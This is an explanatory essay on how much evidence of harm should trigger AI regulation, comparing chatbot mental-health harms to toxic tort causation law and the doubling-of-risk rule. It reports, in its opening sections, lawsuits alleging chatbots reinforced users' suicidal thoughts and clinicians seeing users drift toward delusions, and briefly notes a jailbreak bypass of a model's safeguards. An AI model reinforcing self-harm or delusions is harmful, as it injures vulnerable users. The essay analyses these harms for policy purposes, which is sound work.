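# How much evidence of harm should trigger regulation of an AI behavior

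## The question, and the legal terms it rests on

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when evidence of harm is strong enough to act on. Harmful AI behavior is something a model does, such as encouraging self-harm or breaking into a computer system, that injures people or exposes them to injury. Evidence of it comes from lawsuits, doctors' case reports, surveys, companies' usage data and laboratory tests, but a regulator rarely has conclusive proof when it has to decide. Waiting may leave people exposed to a real danger, while acting early may take away a useful product because of a danger that turns out not to exist. The evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be for a particular regulatory action, such as a warning or a ban, to be justified or lawful.

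Research on chatbots and mental health shows what kind of evidence a regulator has. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. It cites an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Even an exact figure would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced suicidal thoughts in users who then killed themselves, but Diel and colleagues point out that such allegations neither represent users in general nor establish a cause. They also cite surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to these systems for mental health purposes, and early reviews that found some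 promise in them as clinical tools, so a broad restriction would probably deprive some people of help they value. Some US states have begun by seeking more evidence. In June 2026 they subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

A sharper dispute began the same month, on June 12, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the order after 18 days.

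That dispute mixed together three questions. The first was how strong the evidence was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The second was how strong the evidence had to be. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The two sides could have disagreed about this threshold even if they had agreed on every fact. The third was whether the government had to prove that Fable 5 was dangerous or Anthropic had to prove that it was safe. In practice, Anthropic did much of the work. It tested the reported technique and trained a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless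 requests. These details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the episode looked. Still, the episode supports the complaint in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak.

People who agree that the evidence is thin can still disagree about what to do, so the wider policy debate is easier to follow if those questions are kept apart. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote seventeen authors who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy." Casper and colleagues worry that too high a standard is self-defeating when it also delays rules meant to produce the missing evidence. The disagreement is mostly about how high the standard should be, and for which rules.

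### Why toxic torts are a useful comparison

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, and in a toxic tort the injury is a disease that the plaintiff blames on a drug, a chemical or some other exposure. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, illustrates the difficulty of proving the cause with the example of a passenger whose car hits a tree. If the passenger climbs out with a broken arm, hardly anyone would doubt the cause. If the same passenger later develops lung cancer, an inquiry may not find the cause. Lung cancer usually takes 20 years or more to appear, and smoking, radon gas or asbestos could have caused it in that time. Scientists also understand how a bone breaks far better than how a tumor starts.

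An early case that Gold and colleagues reprint, *Stubbs v. City of Rochester*, shows how a plaintiff can get past this. In 1910 the city of Rochester, New York, negligently let sewage-tainted river water into part of its drinking supply, and a factory worker named Stubbs caught typhoid fever. The city's lawyers listed other ways to catch typhoid, including infected milk, shellfish and contact with a carrier, and argued that Stubbs had to rule them all out. New York's highest court disagreed in 1919. Medicine had not yet identified every source of typhoid, so nobody could have met that demand. Stubbs instead showed that 180 of the city's 223 typhoid cases in 1910 fell between August and November, and that 58 other people who drank the water in the affected district had caught the disease. The court held that a jury could reasonably infer from this pattern, the opinions of doctors and the fact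 that Stubbs drank the water daily at work that the water had caused his illness.

A person who falls into a suicidal crisis after weeks of conversation with a chatbot is in much the same position as Stubbs. Suicidal crises have many causes and were common long before chatbots existed. The harm also builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, reports that clinicians see a minority of users drift "over days or weeks" toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. If chatbots do add to the number of such crises, the increase will be visible mainly when many users are compared with many non-users. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to toxic substances and adds that the people harmed are "nearly certain to be unidentifiable at an individual level." That seems too strong for chatbots, since a transcript can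 tie a particular conversation to a particular person, but it fairly describes small effects spread over a large population.

### Where the comparison is weaker

Some harmful AI behavior is more like the car crash than the cancer. When a model breaks into a computer system, the intrusion leaves records, and investigators can often trace it step by step with little need for population statistics. Toxic tort law is most useful for understanding slow harms with many possible causes, and psychological harm is the clearest example.

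Unlike chemicals, models also change. Asbestos is the same substance in every decade, so a court can still learn something about it from a study of workers exposed in the 1950s. A study of chatbot users may concern a version that the developer has since replaced. Diel and colleagues describe how OpenAI added protective features to ChatGPT in October 2025, after which early independent analyses suggested that the update carried risks of its own. They conclude that researchers will have to keep investigating harms as the technology changes. Old evidence may overstate the danger of the current model, but a developer's announcement that it has fixed a problem is not evidence that the fix works.

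The biggest difference is that anyone with access to a model can experiment on it. Randomized experiments are the best way to establish a cause, but researchers cannot knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for US judges. Instead, they have to compare people who were exposed anyway with people who were not, and the two groups may also differ in diet, age, genes or many other ways. Toxicologists do run experiments, but on animals and human cells, so they have to determine whether the results carry over to people. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes how each discipline has to rely on the others for this reason.

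A tester can put the same request to a model a thousand times without hurting anyone. This measures the model's propensity, meaning how often it behaves in a given way under stated conditions, as distinct from whether it can behave that way at all. Testers can also compare models directly. During the 18 days of the Fable 5 order, Anthropic tested at least eight other models for the most serious part of the reported behavior and found that all of them could do the same. But these tests cover only what the model does. Finding out whether a reply injures the person who reads it means studying people, and the ethical limits on experiments apply there.

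Exposure to a chatbot is also easier to measure than exposure to smoke. Gold and colleagues note that a researcher measuring a smoker's intake would need to know the type of tobacco, how far down each cigarette was smoked and how deeply the person inhaled, over several decades. A chatbot company can store every word of every conversation, but the developer holds those records and may not keep them for long. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, which would cover a crisis that developed over two weeks but only the last month of one that took six months.

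### Standards, burdens and two kinds of causation

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence a decision-maker needs before treating a claim as proved. In most US civil cases the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely true than not. The burden of proof is separate and has two parts. The party with the burden of production must put forward enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favor, or the judge will end the case. The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the jury, and it loses if the jury remains undecided.

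The trial judge had dismissed Stubbs's case. The higher court decided only that he had met his burden of production, and it sent the case back for a jury to decide either way. Section 28 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often consult, places the burden of proving causation on the plaintiff, with an exception for some cases in which the plaintiff cannot tell which of several defendants caused the harm. A regulator can divide the burdens differently. For example, it could require a developer to hand over its test results, which is a burden of production, but keep the burden of showing that the model is dangerous.

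Courts also distinguish general causation, which is whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm in anyone, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's harm. Green and colleagues and Gold and colleagues both use the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's smoking studies from the 1950s, which found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of nonsmokers. That is strong evidence of general causation, but it does not identify which smokers with lung cancer would have avoided the disease if they had never smoked.

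The two questions merge for what lawyers call a signature disease, one with only one known cause. In the 1960s, for example, doctors found a vaginal cancer in young women that had previously appeared only in women of middle age or older, and researchers traced it to DES, a drug the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy. People develop delusions without ever using a chatbot, so a diagnosis alone cannot establish that a chatbot was the cause, even though the phrase "AI psychosis" may suggest a signature disease.

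Courts differ in how strictly they apply the distinction. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reaffirmed in two 2025 decisions, *Ruffin v. BP* and *Williams v. BP*, that toxic tort plaintiffs must prove general and specific causation independently. The American Law Institute is less strict: it treats the two as ways to organize a court's analysis, and courts may not need to address them separately in some cases.

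### Relative risk

Group studies usually report their results as a relative risk (RR), the risk of harm among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. In a hypothetical study, researchers spend a year following 10,000 people who use a product and 10,000 similar people who do not.

| | People | Cases of harm in a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Unexposed | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

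The relative risk (RR) is 0.3% divided by 0.1%, or 3. An RR of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and an RR below 1 would mean fewer cases in the exposed group. Without the product, we would expect about 10 cases among the exposed, so 20 of the 30 are extra. This share, two thirds, is called the excess fraction and equals (RR − 1)/RR.

Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of harm (cases divided by non-cases) in the two groups. Here it is (30/9,970) ÷ (10/9,990), or about 3.01, almost the same as the relative risk. The difference is larger when the harm is common. Gold and colleagues give an example in which 40 of 100 exposed people and 20 of 200 unexposed people fall ill, so the relative risk is 4 but the odds ratio is 6. A reader who mistook that odds ratio for a relative risk would overestimate the relative risk by 50%.

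A relative risk of 3 is an association, and something other than the product may explain it. If the users in the table were lonelier than the non-users to begin with, loneliness could account for some or all of the 20 extra cases. The ratio also doesn't measure how common the harm is. It would still be 3 if the table had 3 cases among users and 1 among non-users, and then the product could account for at most 2 extra cases in 10,000 users.

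### What a court decides and what a regulator decides

A court in a tort case decides whether the defendant should pay for an injury one person has already suffered, while a regulator tries to prevent injuries to many, mostly unidentified people. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this as the difference between liability after the harm, which injured people enforce through lawsuits, and safety standards before it, which a public authority enforces. AI developers already face liability. Another Lawfare essay notes that a developer whose system causes physical harm or property damage may have to pay if it was negligent in developing, storing or releasing the system.

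Tort law decides claims one person at a time, so a plaintiff must prove specific causation. Gold and colleagues explain that a regulator needs to show only general causation, often on a lower standard than the preponderance of the evidence, depending on the words of the statute. The regulator must also consider how many people are affected, which is irrelevant to whether one plaintiff wins.

Suppose the exposed group in the table had 12 cases instead of 30. The relative risk would be 1.2, and only 2 of the 12 cases would be extra. Without other evidence, none of the 12 people could show that the product had more likely than not caused their harm, and many courts would reject their claims under a rule that the risk must at least double. Yet if the association is causal and 100 million people use the product, those 2 extra cases in 10,000 come to 20,000 injuries a year, all of which a regulator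 would ignore if it used the court's test.

Regulators still have reason to require more than minimal evidence, because a mistaken recall affects every user of a product, while a mistaken verdict makes one defendant pay one plaintiff. The American Law Institute observes that even a scientist's judgment about causation can depend on which error would be worse, as when caution favors calling an uncertain substance toxic because the harm it might do far outweighs the benefit of using it. A regulator also has to weigh the consequences of each error, but it has more options than a court. The states that subpoenaed OpenAI needed much less evidence to justify demanding documents than they would need to justify taking ChatGPT off the market.

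## The doubling-of-risk rule in toxic tort law

A plaintiff in a toxic tort case has to prove that an exposure caused their own disease, but the evidence is often a study of thousands of other people. As a rule of thumb, many courts infer that the exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's disease if it more than doubles the risk of that disease. Some of these courts also reject any claim that rests on a smaller increase. The inference is much easier to defend than the rejection of claims below the threshold, which is the subject of most of the disagreement among judges.

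### From a relative risk to a probability

The rule starts from the excess fraction, which is the share of users' cases that are extra compared with non-users. In the earlier hypothetical study, each group has 10,000 people, and there are 10 cases of harm among the non-users. Assume that the product causes the difference between the groups. At a relative risk of RR, the users have 10 × RR cases, of which 10 × (RR − 1) are extra, so the excess fraction is (RR − 1)/RR. The 10 cancels out, so the fraction does not depend on how common the harm is among non-users.

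| Relative risk | Cases among users | Would have happened anyway | Extra | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The extra cases become a majority when (RR − 1)/RR passes one half, which happens when RR passes 2.

To apply this group calculation to an individual plaintiff, a court treats the plaintiff as a random pick from the users who fell ill. At a relative risk of 3, a random pick has a two-thirds chance of being one of the extra cases. The court takes that figure as the probability of causation, meaning the chance that the exposure caused this person's harm, and compares it with the preponderance standard, which requires more than 50%.

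A relative risk of exactly 2 is not enough for a plaintiff who has the burden of persuasion, because the exposure is then only as likely as not to have caused the harm. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, give the example of 50 cases among 1,000 exposed people and 25 among 1,000 unexposed people. Someone picked at random from the 50 is as likely to be a background case as an extra one. Judges sometimes miss the distinction between doubling and more than doubling the risk. Lady Justice Smith, an English appeal judge, wrote in 2009 that a claimant could succeed by showing that the exposure had "at least doubled" the risk, and Laleng and Feeny think she probably meant "more than doubled."

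The random pick is a legal step, not a scientific one. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, describe group studies as a search for "the effects of causes," whereas a court starts with one person's disease and looks for its cause. Green and colleagues explain why many epidemiologists resist the step, using a container in which 60% of the balls are blue. If someone draws a ball and hides it behind a screen, a statistician of the frequentist school, who applies probabilities only to repeated events, will not say that it has a 60% chance of being blue, because it already either is or isn't. Courts still have to decide the individual case. Epidemiologists also object to the arithmetic itself, for example because an exposure may only bring forward a disease the person would have developed later.

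### How doubling became a requirement

Early courts applied the rule both for and against plaintiffs. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer*, a defense-side list of decisions, includes *Cook v. United States* (1982), about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof. Two years later, in litigation by Vietnam veterans over the herbicide Agent Orange, a federal judge required at least a doubling of risk, but only "if epidemiological studies alone are relied upon." The judge distinguished courts from regulators, which may restrict a substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship."

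The rule became an obstacle for plaintiffs in lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. In one case, the parents of Amy DeLuca, who was born with severe birth defects, relied on the expert Alan Done. According to Munson's case summary, *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Done used the same data as other experts but reported relative risks without emphasis on statistical significance. The trial judge excluded his analysis and ended the case because the family had no other evidence of a causal link. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed that decision in 1990, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1992) recounts. But the appeals court added that the family would have to show a relative risk above 2 if Done's figures were their only evidence. The family lost again in the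 trial court in 1992, and the appeals court affirmed a year later.

The Ninth Circuit (1995) went further in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, which the US Supreme Court had sent back to it with a new test for expert evidence. Two children with limb defects had sued over Bendectin. The judges noted that birth defects occur in 2–3% of births whether or not the mother took the drug, mostly from unknown causes. They held that to prove causation, a study would have to show that Bendectin more than doubled a child's risk of such defects, and they refused to admit the plaintiffs' expert testimony. The requirement made some sense for this injury, because when the causes of a condition are mostly unknown, a doctor cannot rule them out for a particular child, and the court has little evidence besides group statistics.

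Bendectin was also an easy case for a strict rule. Goldberg (2014), in *Epidemiological Uncertainty, Causation, and Drug Product Liability*, notes that scientists never established any link between the drug and birth defects, and that US regulators approved it again for morning sickness 30 years after its withdrawal. A strict rule therefore probably denied compensation to few deserving plaintiffs in these cases. The judges did not have to decide how to treat a drug that raised a risk by half.

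The Texas Supreme Court adopted the requirement in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), and later extended it. Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old who had lived with heart disease for two decades, died of a heart attack within a month of starting the painkiller Vioxx. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, Justice Hecht (2011) wrote for the court that *Havner*'s requirements applied and that Garza's family had not met them, so it would receive nothing. Lawyers read the decision as requiring two independent studies that each show a doubled risk among people in circumstances substantially similar to the plaintiff's, according to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011). According to GRSM's *Texas Supreme Court Reaffirms Sufficiency Standards for Establishing Causation*, the requirement applies to randomized trials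 as well as observational studies.

According to both law-firm notes, Texas applies this test to general causation, but the arithmetic above cannot justify that. If good studies establish a relative risk of 1.5, the drug does cause the disease in some people, even though a randomly chosen patient is probably not one of them. The argument for a threshold at this stage must be that small associations are unreliable, because a modest flaw in a study can produce them. Michael Green has made this argument, according to a footnote in Green and colleagues' chapter. The concern is reasonable for observational studies, but it is weaker for a large randomized trial, and it gives no particular reason to set the threshold at 2.

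In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court applied the rule to mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The majority set aside a jury's verdict because the Bostic family had not shown how much exposure it takes to double the risk. A dissent from the Texas Supreme Court (2014) decision called the reasoning "illogical," since scientists had by then shown that even low exposures can cause the disease. The court's *Concurring Opinion* replies that if a little asbestos can cause mesothelioma, studies will show a doubled risk at a low dose, and plaintiffs need only prove a comparable exposure. This argument depends on someone having studied people with exposures that low.

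English courts took up the idea a little later. In *XYZ v. Schering* (2002), women who had taken newer contraceptive pills sued over blood clots, and their claim depended on showing that those pills more than doubled the risk compared with older ones. The judge found that they did not, and the women lost. Lady Justice Smith's remark about doubling came in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which concerned a woman who died of mesothelioma. Her light exposure to asbestos at work had raised her risk by only 18%. When the case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2011, Lord Rodger told lower courts not to follow the remark. However, the court decided the case under a special rule for mesothelioma, and its members disagreed about doubling in general. Laleng and Feeny conclude that the court did not reject the test as a matter of law, and defendants still rely on it. In *Mather v. Ministry of Defence* (2021),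 the ministry argued that a claim over multiple sclerosis had to fail unless the exposure had more than doubled the claimant's risk.

### Sufficient, required, or one factor among several

These decisions use the same threshold differently. In *Cook*, a plaintiff with a relative risk above 2 could win without further proof of specific causation. Under *Daubert* and *Havner*, a plaintiff needed a relative risk above 2 to reach a jury. Other courts weigh the relative risk alongside everything else known about the plaintiff.

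The arithmetic supports the first use if the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in it. It doesn't support the second, because the preponderance standard applies to all the evidence in a case and a relative risk summarizes only part of it. A relative risk of 1.5 means that the exposure probably did not cause the plaintiff's disease if the court knows nothing else about the plaintiff, but courts usually know much more.

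The New Jersey Supreme Court took this view in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), brought by the widow of a man who had worked with asbestos and died of colon cancer. The trial judge had ruled against her because the relative risk was below 2, and the higher court reversed. A federal court applying New Jersey law repeated the principle in *Magistrini v. One Hour Martinizing Dry Cleaning* (2002). In a passage quoted by Green and colleagues, it weighed a relative risk of 2 with the other evidence and did not treat it as a "password to a finding of causation." Schachtman Law's list also includes *Magistrini*, but quotes only a passage that calls a relative risk above 2 the threshold. The list is useful for finding cases, including several that went against defendants, but its descriptions need checking against the opinions.

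*In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2002) is more striking because it came from the Ninth Circuit, which had also decided *Daubert* seven years earlier. People who had lived near a plutonium plant in Washington State blamed its radioactive emissions for their illnesses. The trial judge required each of them to show a dose large enough to double the risk, and the appeals court reversed. In *Daubert*, nobody had shown that Bendectin could cause birth defects, whereas scientists already accepted that radiation causes cancer. Because general causation was settled, the court saw no reason to stop plaintiffs from using evidence about themselves. The Tennessee Supreme Court had similarly called a doubled risk relevant but not legally required in *McDaniel v. CSX Transportation* (1997).

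### What evidence about the individual can change

In the main method, which lawyers call differential etiology, an expert lists the known causes of a disease and checks which could apply to the plaintiff. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease for which genes account for half the background cases. If tests rule out a genetic cause in the plaintiff, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough.

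The table shows why. At a relative risk of 1.5, the users have 15 cases, of which 5 are extra, 5 are genetic and 5 are other background cases. The plaintiff cannot be one of the genetic cases, which leaves 10 cases, half of them extra. Any relative risk above 1.5 therefore makes the product the more likely cause. In general, suppose the plaintiff can rule out causes that account for a share *f* of background cases, and the product acts independently of those causes. The probability of causation then rises from (RR − 1)/RR to (RR − 1)/(RR − *f*), and the relative risk the plaintiff needs falls from 2 to 2 − *f*.

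This does not always help the injured person. Laleng and Feeny imagine a healthy 30-year-old woman who develops a blood clot in her leg about a week after an 11½-hour flight. Her accident insurance excludes clots caused by long flights, and one review of the research suggests a relative risk of 1.7. Based on that figure alone, there is a 41% chance that the flight caused the clot, so the insurer could not rely on the exclusion. But she has no known risk factors for clots. If those factors account for 40% of background cases, the probability rises to 0.7/1.3, or 54%, and the insurer wins, though it would have lost under a strict cutoff at a relative risk of 2.

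Other facts can lower the figure. In litigation over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex, a federal judge would not let an expert apply a relative risk found in patients on one dose to people who took half that dose. A high background risk can also lower the figure. Suppose a product adds 20 cases per 10,000 people in every group. For people with a background risk of 10 per 10,000, the relative risk is 3, but for people with a background risk of 40 per 10,000, it is only 1.5, and the excess fraction falls from 67% to 33%. A chatbot company might make this argument against a plaintiff with a long history of suicidal crises.

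The argument fails if the two causes multiply each other's effects. The American Law Institute gives the example of Brett, a smoker who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Asbestos alone multiplies the risk by 5, smoking alone by 12, and the two together by 60. A smoker who wasn't exposed to asbestos would have 12 times the ordinary risk, so 48 of every 60 cancers among exposed smokers, or 80%, would not have occurred without the asbestos. Who could prove a claim therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot adds a fixed risk for every user or multiplies the risk of those who are already vulnerable. An average relative risk for all users would not show which it does.

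Differential etiology depends on knowing the other possible causes. It helps little with most birth defects, because an expert cannot rule out a cause that nobody has identified. It also cannot usually establish general causation, because ruling out other causes does not show that a product is capable of causing the harm.

### Why some courts also want significance and a second study

A study can only estimate relative risk, and chance can move the estimate a long way when there are few cases. Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval with the estimate. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A result is statistically significant at the usual level if the interval excludes 1, which means no difference in risk. The hypothetical study gives the following approximate intervals at three sizes.

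| People in each group | Cases, users and non-users | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 and 1 | 3 | 0.3 to 29 |
| 10,000 | 30 and 10 | 3 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 300 and 100 | 3 | 2.4 to 3.8 |

All three studies pass a test based only on the estimated relative risk. The smallest is nearly worthless as evidence, because its results are compatible with a product that triples the risk, has no effect or even protects people. The middle study is statistically significant, so it would satisfy a court that requires significance and a doubled estimate, but its confidence interval extends well below the threshold of 2. Only the largest study gives good grounds for saying that the risk has more than doubled.

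Statistical significance is separate from the size of an effect. In *Allison v. McGhan* (1999), a breast implant case, a federal appeals court dismissed a statistically significant relative risk of 1.24 as too close to 1 to deserve serious consideration. In *Smith v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2003), a federal court in North Carolina required both statistical significance and a large effect, along with data that fit the plaintiff's exposure and the time the disease took to appear.

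Courts have good reason to want a second study. If researchers run 40 well-designed studies of a harmless drug, about two will produce statistically significant results by chance, and one of those will probably point toward harm. A plaintiff's lawyer can then present that study alone. The *Havner* court rejected isolated significant results when other studies did not confirm them. A second study by different researchers also guards against a mistake made only in the first, although two studies with the same flaw can reach the same wrong result.

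A fixed requirement also means that someone has to pay for the studies and wait for them. Goldberg also warns lawyers against confusing the 5% significance level with the standard of proof. The significance level limits how often researchers will report a difference when none exists. It does not mean that they must be 95% certain of a cause, and a civil court requires only a probability above 50%. A small study may fail to reach significance because it had too few cases to detect a real effect.

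### The Restatement and the Reference Manual

US judges often turn to two reference works on this question, and neither supports a strict cutoff. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005, proposed final draft) accepts in comment c to section 28 that a relative risk above 2 is generally enough for a case to reach a jury, if the study has found a genuine causal relationship and measured it reasonably well. But it calls requiring a doubling "usually inappropriate," since a smaller increase may be enough or a larger one too little, depending on the case. It is just as critical of fixed rules about statistical significance, and describes one court's insistence on statistically significant population studies in every Bendectin case as the "high water mark" of overreliance on scientific thresholds.

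The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the federal courts' research agency helps produce for judges, has become more cautious about the doubling-of-risk rule. Its first edition, in 1994, called a relative risk above 2 "the threshold" for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused an individual's disease. Courts repeated that wording for years, including the Mississippi Supreme Court in 2008. In the third edition, from 2011, Green and colleagues instead attribute the reasoning to "some courts" and set out its assumptions. They report that a few courts have let plaintiffs proceed with a relative risk below 2 when other evidence supported their claims. They also stress that the threshold comes from courts and legal commentators, and that epidemiologists use no such cutoff.

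Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025) extensively revised every guide from the third edition or assigned it to new authors for the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*. Green remains an author of the epidemiology chapter, joined by Steve Gold, another law professor, and new scientists. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* reports, from what it calls a cursory comparison, that much of the chapter carries over from the third edition, but this is too general to establish that the discussion of doubling is unchanged. The same article accuses Gold and Green of siding with plaintiffs' lawyers, though the accusation comes from those lawyers' usual opponents. A fairer caution is that Green was also one of the two principal drafters of the *Restatement*'s section on causation, so the agreement between the two works carries less weight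 than it would if different people had written them.

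## Objections to the doubling rule, and what a regulator should count instead

The doubling rule treats the excess fraction, the share of exposed people's cases beyond the number expected without the exposure, as the probability that the exposure caused any one of those cases. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has long argued that the two quantities differ. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), he called equating them one of the most common errors experts make, and complained that it had spread into court precedents and legislation. If he is right, a court that rejects every claim below a relative risk of 2 may turn away people whom the exposure probably harmed.

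### Harm that would have come later

Suppose 100 people in an exposed group develop a disease over 20 years, and a perfect comparison group shows that only 50 would have done so without the exposure. The relative risk is 2 and the excess fraction is 50%. At least 50 of the cases are due to the exposure. The other 50 people would have fallen ill within the 20 years anyway, but the exposure may have made some or all of them ill sooner. The share of cases it caused could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if it hastened none of these 50 cases, to 100%, if it hastened all of them. The case counts would be the same either way, so they cannot narrow the range.

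Hastening a disease counts as causing it in law. Courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. A defendant who only hastened the harm may owe smaller damages but is still treated as having caused it.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why a bigger study would not help. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when 18 would be expected to without the radiation. The radiation may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six people who would have fallen ill soon after the 20 years fell ill before the end. Or it may have caused leukemia through mutations in six people and had no effect on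 the rest. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but the radiation caused all 24 leukemias in the first case and only six in the second. Telling the two apart requires knowing how radiation causes leukemia, which researchers could not learn by counting more soldiers.

The gap can be large enough to reverse a verdict. In another of their examples, an exposure halves everyone's remaining lifespan. If death rates are constant, the exposed people die at exactly twice the usual rate. A court that used this ratio would calculate a 50% probability of causation and reject every claim, even though the exposure shortened every life. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a smaller example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early in the study, and their twin dies later in the study. The other pair survives. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is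 1, even though the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

Even if a user with a long history of suicidal crises would have had another one anyway, a chatbot may have brought it on sooner, and a study that only counts crises over several years would miss this.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

*Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts* (Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg, 2014) traces the problem to a mismatch between group studies, which measure the effects of a cause, and courts, which have to decide what caused a particular harm. It argues that the courts' question needs its own framing and possibly different data.

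Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the difference with an invented example. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large randomized trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, she can use these figures to decide. Now suppose she took the aspirin, her headache went away, and she wants to know whether the aspirin was the reason. She would need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

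The trial does limit the answer. Out of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, aspirin made the difference for the other 18, or 60% of those who recovered with it. But aspirin might also prevent some people from recovering. If the 12 are all among the 70 who do not recover with aspirin, then aspirin made the difference for all 30. The probability that aspirin cured Ann's headache is therefore between 60% and 100%. No trial can narrow this range by itself, because nobody can both take the aspirin and go without it.

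For a rare harm, the same reasoning puts the probability of causation between 1 − 1/RR, which is the excess fraction, and 100%. A relative risk of 3 gives a range of 67% to 100%, and a relative risk of 1.5 gives 33% to 100%. The doubling rule is therefore sound in one direction. If the study is good and the plaintiff resembles the people in it, a relative risk above 2 does mean that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm. But *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) points out that a relative risk below 2 does not mean that the exposure probably didn't cause the harm.

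To get a single figure instead of a range, a court has to assume that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. Dawid and colleagues note that data can sometimes refute this assumption but can never confirm it. The assumption seems reasonable for asbestos but much less so for chatbots, which may comfort some distressed users and make others worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of users would have had 50 crises without a chatbot. The chatbot prevents 30 of them but causes 40 others, so the group has 60. The relative risk is 1.2 and the excess fraction is 17%, yet the chatbot caused 40 of the 60 crises, or 67%.

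More information about the person can narrow the range. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, half the people in a trial have a trait that affects their response to treatment. Among people with the trait, 60% recover with treatment and 12% without. Among the rest, treatment cuts recovery from 24% to 12%. The overall relative risk is 2, so the lower limit for someone who recovered after treatment is 50%. If we know the person has the trait, the limit rises to 80%. Even if we don't know, it rises to 67%, because most people who recover after treatment have it.

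Records of what people do outside a trial can help too. Suppose records show that 12% of people skip the aspirin and recover. The trial found that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so the people who skipped it and recovered must be everyone who would recover without it. Anyone who took aspirin and recovered therefore would not have recovered without it, and the lower limit rises from 60% to 100%. Chatbot companies have detailed usage records, but this method also needs a trial, and researchers cannot ethically run one if they expect the chatbot to cause crises.

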